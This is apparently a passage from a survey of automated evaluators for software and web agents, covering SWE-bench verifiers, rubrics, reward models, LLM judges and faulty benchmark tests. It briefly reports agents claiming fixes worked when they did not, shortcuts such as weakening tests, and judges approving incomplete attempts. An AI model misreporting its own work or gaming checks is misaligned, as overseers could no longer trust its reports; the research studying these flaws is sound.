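Most of this work uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the issue report and the code from before the developers fixed the issue. The oracle is a set of hidden tests from the project. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. *Pass-to-pass* tests already pass, so a patch that makes one fail has broken something else. A patch resolves the issue only if it passes every test of both kinds.

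### From a patch to a score

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built one evaluator that runs the code and another that reads it. Their agent was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open coding model fine-tuned on successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It made 26 attempts at each issue, and both evaluators ranked the resulting patches.

The first evaluator uses a second agent to explore the repository and write a script of ten tests, which are meant to reproduce the bug and cover unusual inputs. The evaluator also runs the project's existing regression tests and gives 0 to any patch that passes fewer of them than the best patch in the pool. Each remaining patch gets one point for every generated test it passes.

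The second evaluator is a 14-billion-parameter model that Jain and colleagues fine-tuned on correct and incorrect attempts. It reads the issue, the agent's whole trajectory and the patch, then answers YES or NO to whether the attempt succeeded. The score is

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the patch scores 0.75.

| How the patch is chosen | Issues resolved | Share of the gap closed |
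| --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | 34.4% | 0% |
| Model that reads, best of 26 | 42.8% | 28% |
| Tests, best of 26 | 43.7% | 31% |
| Hybrid of the two, best of 26 | 51.0% | 55% |
| Hidden tests (coverage) | 64.4% | 100% |

Perfect selection would add 30 points to the single-attempt rate, and the last column shows how much of that gain each evaluator achieves. With either evaluator, the success rate rose quickly over the first few attempts and then levelled off near 43%, though the pool contained a correct patch for nearly two-thirds of the issues.

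### Why each evaluator levels off

The generated tests often don't distinguish correct patches from incorrect ones. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed on the old code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Many others failed on the developers' fix, mainly because the tests themselves contained errors. Tests of either kind tend to give correct and incorrect patches the same result, and patches that pass the same number of tests tie.

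Jain and colleagues also found *toxic* tests, which pass a wrong patch and fail a correct one. These are rare overall, but on a small share of issues they made up as much as 10% of the generated tests. One toxic test in ten can be enough to rank a wrong patch above a correct one. If the other nine tests pass both patches, the wrong patch passes ten tests and the correct patch passes nine.

The learned verifier has no trouble with ties, because its score can take any value between 0 and 1. However, it seems to rely on what the agent wrote about its own work. In one failed attempt on SymPy, an algebra library, the verifier gave the most attention to two passages where the agent said that it had reproduced the issue and that the fix worked, even though the fix was wrong.

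The evidence that the learned verifier relies on the agent's commentary is weaker than the evidence about the tests. Attention is only a rough guide to what caused an answer. Jain and colleagues also report that a version trained on patches alone reached 37.6%, compared with 42.8% for the full version, and take this as a sign that the full version relies on the commentary. But a trajectory also contains the output of programs the agent ran, which is legitimate evidence, so the drop shows only that the trajectory helps on average.

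### The hybrid score

The two evaluators fail for different reasons, so Jain and colleagues added their scores:

hybrid score = Topₙ(reading score) + test score.

Topₙ leaves a reading score unchanged if it is among the *n* highest in the pool and otherwise replaces it with −∞, which removes the patch. The test score counts whole tests and the reading score is at most 1, so the reading score mostly breaks ties among the remaining patches.

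Suppose patches A and B each pass eight tests and patch C passes nine, while their reading scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. With *n* = 2, only the two patches with the highest reading scores are kept, so C is dropped. Each remaining patch's total is the number of tests it passes plus its reading score, so A beats B by 8.9 to 8.3. Without the cut, C would win with 9.05, perhaps because of a toxic test.

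More than half of the hybrid's gain over reading alone came from tests the projects' developers had already written. Adding only these regression tests raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%. With tests from Agentless, an earlier system that writes them without exploring the repository, the result was 48.8%. Without the Topₙ cut, the hybrid reached 49.8%, a difference of six issues out of 500, which could be noise.

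Using extra computation on the evaluator can also improve results. With 16 repair attempts per issue, five more runs of the testing agent raised the hybrid's result from 47.6% to 49.3%, while five more repair attempts raised it to 48.4%. The testing runs also usually took much less computation. The two options again differ by only four or five issues.

### Reading a patch against a checklist

In the R2E-Gym comparison, evaluators that ran tests and evaluators that read the code performed about equally well. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* with evaluators built on much stronger models, and the evaluators that read the code did better.

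In their own method, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository and writes a *rubric*, a checklist for that issue. The items cover whether the edits stay within the right files, meet the requirements in the issue, avoid shortcuts such as weakening the tests, and should behave correctly when the code runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3. GPT-5 then reads the patch without running any code and marks each item 0 or 1. The score is the weighted share of items that the patch satisfies, so a patch that fails only one item of weight 2 on a checklist with a total weight of 40 scores 0.95.

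Raghavendra and colleagues compared the rubrics with four other ways to choose among 16 attempts:

- *Self-consistency* picks the patch whose text is most similar to the other patches.
- The *patch classifier* is GPT-5 reading the issue and the patch, with no checklist.
- *Generated tests* come from Sonnet 4.5, which explores the repository before writing them.
- *Patch similarity* has Sonnet 4.5 write its own fix, and GPT-5 rates how close each candidate is to it.

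The pools came from two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B. The shares below use a random pick from the same pool as the baseline.

| Best of 16 | Qwen3-32B | Share of the gap closed | Qwen3-Coder | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pick | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Self-consistency | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
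| Patch similarity | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 62% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Hidden tests (coverage) | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The generated tests did barely better than picking the most typical patch, which requires no understanding of the code. One reason may be that the score excluded the projects' regression tests, which had added 4.5 points to the R2E-Gym hybrid. Another may be that tests written by a strong model still have the faults that Jain and colleagues found. The low score fits that explanation, but Raghavendra and colleagues did not measure how many of their tests distinguished between the patches.

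Comparing the rubric's 62% and 56% with the R2E-Gym hybrid's 55% would mean little, because the patches come from different agents and the pools differ in size. An evaluator can close a larger share of the gap simply because the wrong patches in its pool are easier to spot.

The rubric comes first in both pools, leading the patch classifier by 3.5 and 4.0 points, or roughly 20 issues each time. Each result has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Because the evaluators rank the same patches, a paired test could settle whether the lead is real, but Raghavendra and colleagues report none.

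All of the reading methods in the table received the patch without the trajectory, so that the agent's commentary could not influence the judge. The rubric's result therefore shows that a reading method can work well without the trajectory. Information about the code matters more, since the result fell by 4.0 points on the first pool and 1.4 on the second when Sonnet 4.5 wrote its rubrics from the issue report alone. Without repository access, an agent might write an item that only checks whether the patch changes the relevant code path, whereas an agent that has searched the files can name the class and method.

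The model also matters far more for writing the rubric than for marking it. On the Qwen3-Coder pool, rubrics written by the strongest models gave about 54%. Those written by Qwen3-32B gave about 43%, only a few points above a random pick. The four markers tested, from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, gave between 52.6% and 55.0%. Writing the rubric and marking 16 patches cost about $0.29 per issue, compared with $0.52 for the generated tests.

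### A reward model that can read the whole attempt

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, used the YES-or-NO design of the R2E-Gym reader but trained a larger model on far more data, about 100,000 attempts. They used it to choose among 32 attempts by two open agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. They compared it with evaluators from earlier software-agent systems: test-based ones from Agentless and DeepSWE, and readers from SWE-Gym and DeepSWE.

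Shum and colleagues also measured two properties of each reader's scores. *AUC* is pairwise accuracy with the two attempts drawn from the whole benchmark instead of from one issue. *Calibration error* measures how far the scores are from true probabilities. They computed it by sorting attempts into ten groups by score and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its actual success rate, with larger groups given more weight.

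| | Flash: AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 | Max: AUC | Calibration error | Best of 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single attempt | – | – | 51.6% | – | – | 67.0% |
| Agentless tests | – | – | 52.6% | – | – | 65.0% |
| DeepSWE tests | – | – | 54.6% | – | – | 67.6% |
| SWE-Gym reader | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% | 0.752 | 0.283 | 65.4% |
| DeepSWE reader | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% | 0.740 | 0.139 | 66.2% |
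| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% | 0.768 | 0.047 | 74.6% |

On the stronger agent, three of the four older evaluators did slightly worse than a single attempt, despite having 32 patches to choose from. The deficits were ten issues or fewer and could be chance, but there is no sign of the large gains that similar evaluators brought to weaker agents.

AUC is a poor predictor of how much an evaluator improves search. On Flash, the SWE-Gym reader and SWE-RM differ in AUC by 0.007, yet search gains nothing with one and more than ten points with the other. This is partly because AUC compares attempts at different issues, so scoring easy issues above hard ones raises an evaluator's AUC but doesn't help it choose among attempts at the same issue. For the R2E-Gym reader, Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 across issues but 0.75 within them. AUC also gives equal weight to the whole range of scores, while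 the best of 32 depends on the few highest.

Calibration can't explain the gain by itself either, because rescaling the scores without changing their order would change the calibration error but not which patches are chosen. Calibration matters when a system accepts patches above a fixed threshold or uses the scores as training rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two small learned verifiers that raised best-of-32 results by 4.7 and 4.5 points. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one had three times the calibration error of the other. Training an agent with the better-calibrated verifier was stable, but training with the other collapsed.

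SWE-RM's lead may have a simpler cause, which is that it accepts longer attempts. Its limit is 256,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 for the SWE-Gym verifier and 76,000 for the DeepSWE verifier. Only 12.5% of the attempts in one test fit into 32,000 tokens. When Shum and colleagues limited SWE-RM to 32,000 tokens, the success rate from choosing the best of 32 attempts fell from 74.4% to 67.4%, about the same as for a single attempt. An attempt that exceeds the limit gets no valid score, so it can't be selected even if its final patch is correct.

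Readers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues explain that a larger pool of attempts is more likely to contain an unfamiliar one that the reader greatly overrates.

### Predicting the test report

The evaluator in *SWE-World* reads the patch, writes a predicted test report, and then gives a verdict of 1 or 0. The system averages three verdicts per patch. With eight attempts per issue, this raised the agent's success rate from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same attempts, the R2E-Gym reader reached 59.4% and a reader from the OpenHands project 59.6%.

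These results are not directly comparable, because the *SWE-World* evaluator's prompt includes the developers' own fix and the hidden tests, while the other two evaluators are given neither. An agent in real use could not have this evaluator, because a bug that nobody has repaired has no reference fix. The 68.2% measures how well a model can predict the outcome of known tests without running them, which is useful for training agents when building a working copy of every project would take too many resources.

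Even with that information, the model makes many mistakes. In a separate check, the 32-billion-parameter version judged 75.4% of attempts correctly, with a precision of 77.9% and a true positive rate of 77.0%. Together these figures imply a false positive rate of about 27%. In an experiment with 4,000 training examples, reasoning before the verdict raised accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%.

### When to reject a patch

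In the experiments so far, the agent always submits the top-ranked patch. An agent could instead submit only patches that score at or above a threshold. Iyengar tested this on 492 of the issues, using the published R2E-Gym attempts and reading scores and choosing at random among the accepted patches.

With one attempt per issue, submitting every patch resolved 32.5% of issues, while submitting only those that scored above 0.5 resolved 25.1%. These figures imply that the filter rejected about 23% of the correct patches. It can't raise the resolution rate because it can't correct a wrong patch. Filtering could still be worthwhile where wrong patches do harm, since the resolution rate doesn't reflect the benefit of withholding them.

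When an agent makes more attempts, a filter that rejects one correct patch may still leave another. Iyengar's planning method, which picks a threshold using a labelled sample of other issues, selected no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. On average, a fixed threshold of 0.5 did 2.6 points worse than the best choice in hindsight, and never filtering did 3.6 points worse.

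The reader is also more lenient on easy issues. A version of the planner that ignored this variation picked too strict a threshold at 16 attempts and lost 2.4 points on average. Accounting for the variation reduced the loss to 0.3 points.

### Search when the agent can't go back

All of these evaluators score finished patches. A tree search would use the evaluator before the patch is finished, but it needs to return to earlier states, which software agents often can't do. They usually work in a Docker container, an isolated environment that holds the project and its dependencies. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools for saving a running container don't reliably preserve its background processes and shared memory. Replaying the agent's actions in a new container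 means repeating slow builds and test runs, and differences in timing can lead to a different state.

Zainullina and colleagues therefore tested two methods that never return to an earlier state. Both use a *critic*, a value function for actions. In *one-step lookahead*, which Kim and colleagues also used with Web-Shepherd, the agent proposes several actions and executes the one with the highest score. *Trajectory selection* re-ranks complete attempts by the critic's score for the last action.

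The critic was a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on 80,000 successful and failed attempts. Its training targets were *discounted*, so each step remaining before success multiplied the value by a number γ of at most 1. Success rates were highest when γ was close to 1. Lower values favored quick finishes, and the agent then tended to skip steps such as reproducing the bug or testing the fix.

The results below are for 50 issues drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified. The first agent is a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B, and lookahead chooses among four actions.

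| | Qwen agent | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No critic | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection from 5 attempts | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Lookahead and selection from 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Selection from 10 attempts | 37.6% | – |
| Lookahead and selection from 10 | 44.1% | – |

Lookahead and selection help in different ways, and their combined gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. With ten attempts, lookahead alone adds 9.6 points, selection alone adds 14.8, and the two together add 21.3. The critic also improved GPT-4o's results, although its training data included no attempts by that model. The GPT-4o figures with selection come from a single run, in which the rise from 34% to 40% is a difference of three issues.

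The Qwen agent's averages over repeated runs are precise, but they cover only 50 issues, a small sample of the benchmark. On all 500 issues, the combined method reached 40.8%, even though it had eight actions per step and 15 attempts.

Part of the Qwen agent's success comes from a much cruder evaluator, which checks only whether the agent chose to submit a patch. Attempts that end because the model runs out of room for more text usually contain a serious mistake, so in the table the agent restarts up to ten times until it submits one. This rule alone raised its success rate from 16.2% to 22.8%.

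Lookahead stopped improving at about eight actions per step. It also raised the critic's scores for failed attempts, a sign that the search was selecting for overestimated scores, as described earlier. Zainullina and colleagues suggest retraining the critic on failed attempts from its own search. With more attempts, lookahead's advantage over the unguided agent shrank in both coverage and selected success, much as guided search lost its lead in Yu and colleagues' maths experiments.

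### How good are the hidden tests?

Every percentage in this section is accurate only if the hidden tests are correct. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and advised against using it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had reviewed the issues that models often failed, which made up 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject working solutions.

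About 82 of the 138 reviewed issues had faulty tests, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher because the review left out issues that models usually solve, though such faults are probably rarer there. According to Whale Alert's news summary, *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), the tests for 35.5% of the reviewed issues required particular function names that were missing from the issue report, and the tests for another 18.8% checked unrelated features.

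When these faults make the tests reject every reasonable fix, the issue lowers coverage but adds nothing to the selection gap, because no attempt counts as correct. If one attempt happens to use the required name, however, the issue counts as solvable, and an evaluator that picks an equally good patch with another name is marked wrong. No evaluator that reads only the report and the code could reliably avoid this, so part of the measured gap cannot be closed.

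OpenAI's second objection was that the models' training data included the benchmark's solutions. A model that has memorized the developers' fix can supply a function name it could not have worked out, so scores on the benchmark are a poor guide to how many issues have fair tests. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the review. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a benchmark of longer tasks, where frontier models' scores then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI has since reviewed that benchmark for similar flaws.

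Faulty tests also affect the verifiers trained on their results. Shum and colleagues label an attempt as successful if it passes the fail-to-pass tests supplied with its training task, so a verifier can learn to reject good patches that faulty tests reject. To limit this, they discard tasks that no attempt solved, since the tests for those may be unfair. This removes tests that reject every attempt, but keeps those that an attempt can pass by guessing a name.

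Hidden tests can also be too lenient, like the original HumanEval tests. In a sample of 100 issues, Raghavendra and colleagues examined patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 judged 54% of the failed rubric items to be substantive objections, most often that the patch missed the root cause or an unusual case, and the other 46% to be faults in the rubric, such as requiring one particular fix. One of the disputed patches was for a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, which crashed when users saved a figure with an inset because one part of the code passed an empty value where another needed a drawing object.

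The 54% is weak evidence about the tests. GPT-5 had also marked the patches against the rubrics, so it was partly checking its own verdicts, although it now had the developers' fix and the hidden tests as a reference. The percentage also counts rubric items in cases of disagreement, so it can't be used to estimate how many passing patches are wrong. The developers' fixes scored only 0.82 on average under the Sonnet 4.5 rubrics, largely because the rubrics were too specific about which parts of the code to edit.

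## Learned judges and success scripts on web and computer tasks

Running a project's tests gives some evidence that a patch works. Most web and desktop tasks have no tests, so an agent choosing among its attempts needs a model to judge what happened on the screen.

Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, gave judges of this kind the instruction and the whole attempt as a sequence of screenshots and actions. Numbered boxes marked the buttons and links on web pages, so the judge could tell what "click 38" referred to. Red markers showed where the mouse had gone in desktop tasks. The judges did not receive the agent's reasoning. This removes one source of error, since the R2E-Gym reader seemed to rely on what the agent wrote about its own work. Each judge answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and an attempt was accepted only if the answer was "success".

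A success script can check the site's database or, on desktop tasks, the file the agent saved, whereas a judge has only the screenshots unless it can click around. But the script applies fixed rules to a few parts of that state and mostly ignores how the agent reached it. In one task, the agent had to buy the cheapest canvas print with grapes from a given category. It bought the first search result without comparing prices, and the script still passed the run.

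### Judges that approve too much

Andrade and colleagues tested twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta as judges of about 1,300 attempts. The VisualWebArena attempts came from an agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which succeeded 47% of the time. The attempts on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, came from UI-TARS-1.5, which succeeded 22% of the time.

Every model tended towards approval, which Andrade and colleagues call *agreement bias*. On VisualWebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 90% of the successful attempts and 53% of the failed ones. Across both benchmarks, the false positive rate ranged from 22% for GPT-5 to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Andrade and colleagues report failure detection "as low as 50%", but four of the twelve models caught fewer than half of the failures.

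In a typical case, the agent had to buy the cheapest deodorant with the word "killer" on the packaging. It searched for "deodorant killer", added the first result to the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge wrote that the agent had added the cheapest such deodorant and completed every necessary step. In a more extreme case, the agent gave the location of a classified ad on its first move, before opening any page that showed a location. The judge approved this answer too, and wrote that the location was on the product page.

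Judges from other model families had the same bias, so it isn't only a model's preference for its own work. The bias gets worse when the agent is stronger than the judge. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 58% of the failed attempts by a GPT-4o agent and 72% of those by the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash agent. Iyengar found the same pattern with code, where more of the wrong programs written by strong models passed the tests.

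Longer attempts were easier to judge, probably because they had usually gone obviously wrong. On OSWorld, judges caught 41% of the failures among attempts of up to ten steps and 89% among those of more than 30. Only 2% of the long attempts had succeeded, so this result is weak evidence of how well a judge would do on long attempts by a capable agent.

### Why asking the judge again does not help

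Andrade and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for eight verdicts on each attempt and took the most common one. With this method, the judge caught 48% of VisualWebArena failures, up from 47%.

Majority voting amplifies whichever verdict the judge gives more often on an attempt. If the judge approves one failed attempt 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, a majority of nine verdicts will approve the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. If failed attempts are split equally between these two kinds, voting makes the verdicts more consistent but leaves the false positive rate at 50%.

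Other common fixes did little better. Letting the judge reason at length raised the share of failures caught to 55%. Detailed instructions for different types of web task raised it to 53%, but the judge then accepted only 83% of correct attempts. Giving the judge a web search tool lowered the share of failures caught to 44%, and removing the "partial success" option lowered it to 36%.

When Andrade and colleagues asked for a confidence score instead, 74% of the attempts landed in the top tenth of the scale. Rescaling the scores against known results made almost no difference, because attempts with the same score stay tied after rescaling. A search that picks the highest score would have to choose at random among many tied attempts.

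One correction did work. It counted an attempt as a success only if the share of favorable verdicts, out of eight, reached a threshold learned from 605 labelled attempts. The judge then caught 68% of the failures, up from 41% on the same attempts. So the verdicts do help identify worse attempts, even though most of them are favorable. But this correction needs hundreds of attempts with known results, and people use judges mainly because they don't have those.

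### Describing the task before judging the attempt

Andrade and colleagues' own remedy, *self-grounded verification*, needs no labels. It calls the same model twice. In the first call, the model gets only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes how people usually do such a task. In the second, it gets that description along with the attempt, and gives its verdict. In the deodorant example, the first call listed steps such as sorting by price and checking out. The second call's output pointed out that the agent had never sorted by price, and gave the verdict "partial success".

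The benefit depends on separating the description from the verdict. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 71% of the VisualWebArena failures with two separate calls, but 49% when one prompt asked for both. When the model can already see the attempt, it tends to write a description that fits the attempt.

The results below combine both benchmarks.

| Judge | Correct accepted, one step | Wrong accepted, one step | Correct accepted, two steps | Wrong accepted, two steps |
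| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96% | 66% | 90% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 60% | 92% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 93% | 49% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 45% | 88% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 36% | 87% | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 22% | 85% | 13% |

GPT-4.1 mini gained the most accuracy, from 60% to 74%. Every judge in the table rejected slightly more correct attempts than before. These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and the stronger ones have less bias to remove, so the remedy may help current models less.

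Andrade and colleagues then let the judge intervene while the agent worked. On VisualWebArena, the judge evaluated the attempt whenever the agent tried to stop. If the judge rejected it, the agent received an explanation and kept working. On OSWorld, the judge checked the agent's work every five steps.

| Task success (average of three runs) | VisualWebArena | OSWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent alone | 45% | 22% |
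| With a one-step judge | 46% | 24% |
| With a two-step judge | 54% | 27% |

The nine-point gain on VisualWebArena is about 80 of 910 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. The five-point gain on OSWorld is about 18 of 369 tasks, so it could more easily be due to chance.

In another experiment, the agent repeated whole tasks after reading its own notes on what had gone wrong. Over three rounds, the success rate rose by up to 21 points when the success script served as a perfect judge of each attempt, and by up to 10.4 points, about half as much, with the two-step judge. With the one-step judge, the success rate soon levelled off.

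### Why wrongful approval costs more

A wrongful approval ends the search with a wrong result, while a wrongful rejection usually costs one more attempt. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its attempts at a task. A lenient judge accepts 95% of the correct attempts and 45% of the wrong ones, and a strict judge accepts 55% and 5%. Both give the right verdict 75% of the time. If the agent keeps trying until the judge accepts something, Iyengar's formula gives:

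| Attempts allowed | Lenient judge: correct result | Lenient judge: wrong result | Strict judge: correct result | Strict judge: wrong result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47.5% | 22.5% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 67.3% | 31.9% | 69.7% | 6.3% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 32.1% | 86.4% | 7.9% |

As in the earlier comparison, the stricter evaluator pulls ahead only when the agent can make several attempts.

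In the VisualWebArena runs, the two-step judge wrongly rejected a finished task in 7.4% of cases. These included 6.6% in which the agent kept going and still succeeded, often after checking something it had skipped, and only 0.8% in which the rejection turned a success into a failure. Correct rejections turned about 10% of the tasks from failures into successes.

Rejection does more damage when the agent is short of steps or can't repeat an action. In one of the 0.8% of cases, either Ohio or Pennsylvania was an acceptable answer, but the judge required the cheapest option across both states, and the agent ran out of steps trying to get back to Ohio.

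### The success scripts had faults too

All of these error rates are calculated as if the script's verdict were always correct. Andrade and colleagues compared VisualWebArena's original scripts with human judgments of the same attempts. The scripts passed only 58% of the attempts that people judged successful, and people agreed with 85% of the scripts' passes.

Some scripts misread punctuation or number formats. Others enforced requirements that weren't in the task, such as ending on the product's own page. A few were far too easy to pass. One task asked the agent to subscribe to every forum that met certain conditions, but no forum did, so the script only checked that there were no new subscriptions, and an agent that did nothing passed.

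Andrade and colleagues repaired the clear-cut cases, partly by adding the missing requirements to the instructions, and the scripts' verdicts then matched human judgments 98% of the time. Together with fixes to the simulated websites, the repairs raised the same agent's success rate from 41% to 47%, a gain nearly as large as the one from the two-step judge. Koh and colleagues ran their "ground truth" search before these repairs, so its 43.5% may understate how well the search would have done with a correct signal.

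The repaired scripts still pass an agent that buys the first search result if it happens to be the right item. The two-step judge often rejects such attempts because the agent never checked the price, and the table above counts these rejections as errors. Some of the judge's extra "wrongful" rejections therefore reflect a stricter definition of success than the one the scripts use.

### Choosing among whole attempts

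Two studies from 2026 tested judges by having them choose among finished attempts. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) used 496 tasks from seven benchmarks, of which 189 involve web search and browsing and the rest cover coding, reasoning and tool use. The agent has the tools for every kind of task at once and isn't told which kind it faces.

Going from one attempt to four raised coverage by about 50% on average. The agents then had to pick an attempt without the oracle, by majority vote, by judging each attempt separately, or by comparing two at a time and keeping the better one. All three methods fell short of coverage, and in some cases the results got worse with more attempts.

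GPT-5, as an outside judge, generally did worse than the agents judging themselves. Li and colleagues suggest that a model finds its own way of solving a problem easier to follow. But the agents may simply have been more lenient than GPT-5, since models readily approve failed attempts. Li and colleagues scored self-judgment only on correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would get full marks. The pairwise comparisons don't have this problem, because their score depends on whether the chosen attempt was correct.

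*Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes AdaptRubric, a judge that got much closer to the oracle. It sorts the instruction into one of eight categories, such as creating or deleting something, and looks up a checklist for that category. A model then adds up to two checks based on the instruction's wording. If the task is to add a line at the top of a note, for example, the category's checklist covers whether the right note changed, and the extra check covers where the line went. Other judges passed an attempt that put the line at the bottom.

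The test used 113 phone tasks from AndroidWorld, with ten recorded attempts at each. Every judge ran on the same model, Qwen3-VL-32B. In one version of the test, the search went through up to seven attempts and stopped at the first one the judge accepted. In the other, the judge scored eight attempts and the search picked the one with the highest score.

| Judge | True positive rate | False positive rate | Gain over a random pick, first accepted of 7 | Gain, best of 8 |
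| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OS-Themis | 63% | 10.8% | 2.2 points | 8.0 points |
| DigiRL | 84% | 22.7% | 7.5 points | 8.0 points |
| ZeroGUI | 88% | 15.4% | 10.1 points | 12.4 points |
| AdaptRubric | 88% | 11.2% | 11.9 points | 13.3 points |

The true positive rates follow from the accuracy and other figures that Xiong and colleagues report. With AdaptRubric, stopping at the first accepted attempt solved 64.6% of the tasks. A random pick solved 52.7% and an oracle 69.9%, so the judge closed about 69% of the gap between them.

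OS-Themis accepted the fewest wrong attempts but gained the least from stopping early, because it rejected more than a third of the correct ones. It was about 5.9 times as likely to accept a correct attempt as a wrong one, almost the same ratio as ZeroGUI's 5.7. With unlimited attempts at a single task, the two would therefore level off at about the same success rate, but with seven attempts ZeroGUI gained nearly five times as much.

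AdaptRubric leads ZeroGUI by only two tasks out of 113, and it may have had an advantage because Xiong and colleagues developed its checklists partly from another model's attempts at AndroidWorld tasks. On a separate set of 1,409 attempts from phones, desktops and websites, the checklists raised one judge's accuracy from 81.5% to 86.9%, which is better evidence that they help in general.

### Scoring one click at a time

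Choosing among whole attempts makes no sense if each attempt buys a ticket. Kim and colleagues give this as the reason why Web-Shepherd scores single actions. For each subgoal on its checklist, the model estimates the probability that the answer to "is this done?" is "yes" or "in progress". With L subgoals, the score of an action is

(1/L) · Σ [ P(yes) + 0.5 · P(in progress) ].

Suppose there are four subgoals. The first is almost certainly done (0.9 "yes", 0.1 "in progress"), the second is under way (0.1 "yes", 0.8 "in progress"), and the agent hasn't started the other two. The score is (0.95 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.36.

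Web-Shepherd learned from about 40,000 pairs, each containing a human expert's action and a rejected alternative. The larger version had a nearly perfect mean reciprocal rank of 0.98 on WebArena steps, but a search that never backtracks needs the right action ranked first at every step of the task. The larger version ranked it first at every step on 85% of the WebArena tasks, the smaller one on 60%, and GPT-4o with a checklist on 15%. These percentages are rough because the WebArena set has only 69 examples. On the much larger set from Mind2Web, another collection of web tasks, the larger version got every step right on 51% to 61% of tasks.

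Adding screenshots to the page text often made prompted judges worse. With a checklist, GPT-4o's mean reciprocal rank on the WebArena steps fell from 0.70 to 0.60. Kim and colleagues suspect that the screenshots act as noise.

Web-Shepherd's most common mistakes affect a search in different ways. It may give a low score to scrolling down when the answer is just below the visible part of the page, so the search passes over a good action. It may fail to account for what an earlier action achieved, so the agent repeats that action. Its checklist may also include a step that the site doesn't support, such as applying a filter that doesn't exist, so no action can satisfy that item.

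The agent can also use Web-Shepherd's written comments to revise an action that scores lower than the previous one. This raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate on WebArena-lite from 23.6% to 27.9%, a difference of seven tasks. Choosing the best of five actions had raised it to 34.5%.

The *WebOperator* tree search also scores actions before executing them, with GPT-4o as both agent and evaluator. Its paper describes such scores as short-sighted and imperfect, citing Web-Shepherd, and the search combines these scores with rules. It recalculates priorities at every step, favors reversible actions and postpones irreversible ones. To guard against false success, it lets the agent finish only when that option looks very promising.

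In tests on 155 WebArena-lite tasks, the priority rules produced the largest gain. An agent that generated several actions per step without a search tree solved 85 tasks. Adding a plain tree search lowered this to 80, and better handling of irreversible actions left it unchanged. Adding the priority rules raised it to 91, and a safer way of backtracking raised it to 93. The drop from 85 to 80 could be chance, but it fits the earlier evidence that tree search gains little when it follows imperfect scores directly.

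WebOperator has to identify irreversible actions before it clicks so that it can postpone them. It flags most buttons as risky, except those with labels such as "search" or "back". After the click, it checks the browser's network traffic for a request of a type that usually changes data on the server. Only about 37% of the flagged actions had sent such a request.

### Scoring an outcome before it happens

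A more ambitious approach uses a *world model* to predict the result of an action, then scores the prediction. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae et al., 2024) applied this to web agents. Its world model described in words how the page would change after each candidate action, and a value function scored the descriptions. The agent could compare actions without carrying them out.

The evaluator's score is then only as accurate as the prediction. If the world model predicts a confirmation page for a form that the site would have rejected, even a perfect judge of pages will give the action a high score. Errors also build up when the agent continues from a predicted page, for example over the levels of a tree search.

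Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, tried to make the predictions more reliable for company systems that an agent can neither copy nor reset. If several attempts ran at once in such a system and one deleted a record, the record would be missing for the others. Their method, AWM, simulates the attempts instead, and the simulator can read from the real system but not change it.

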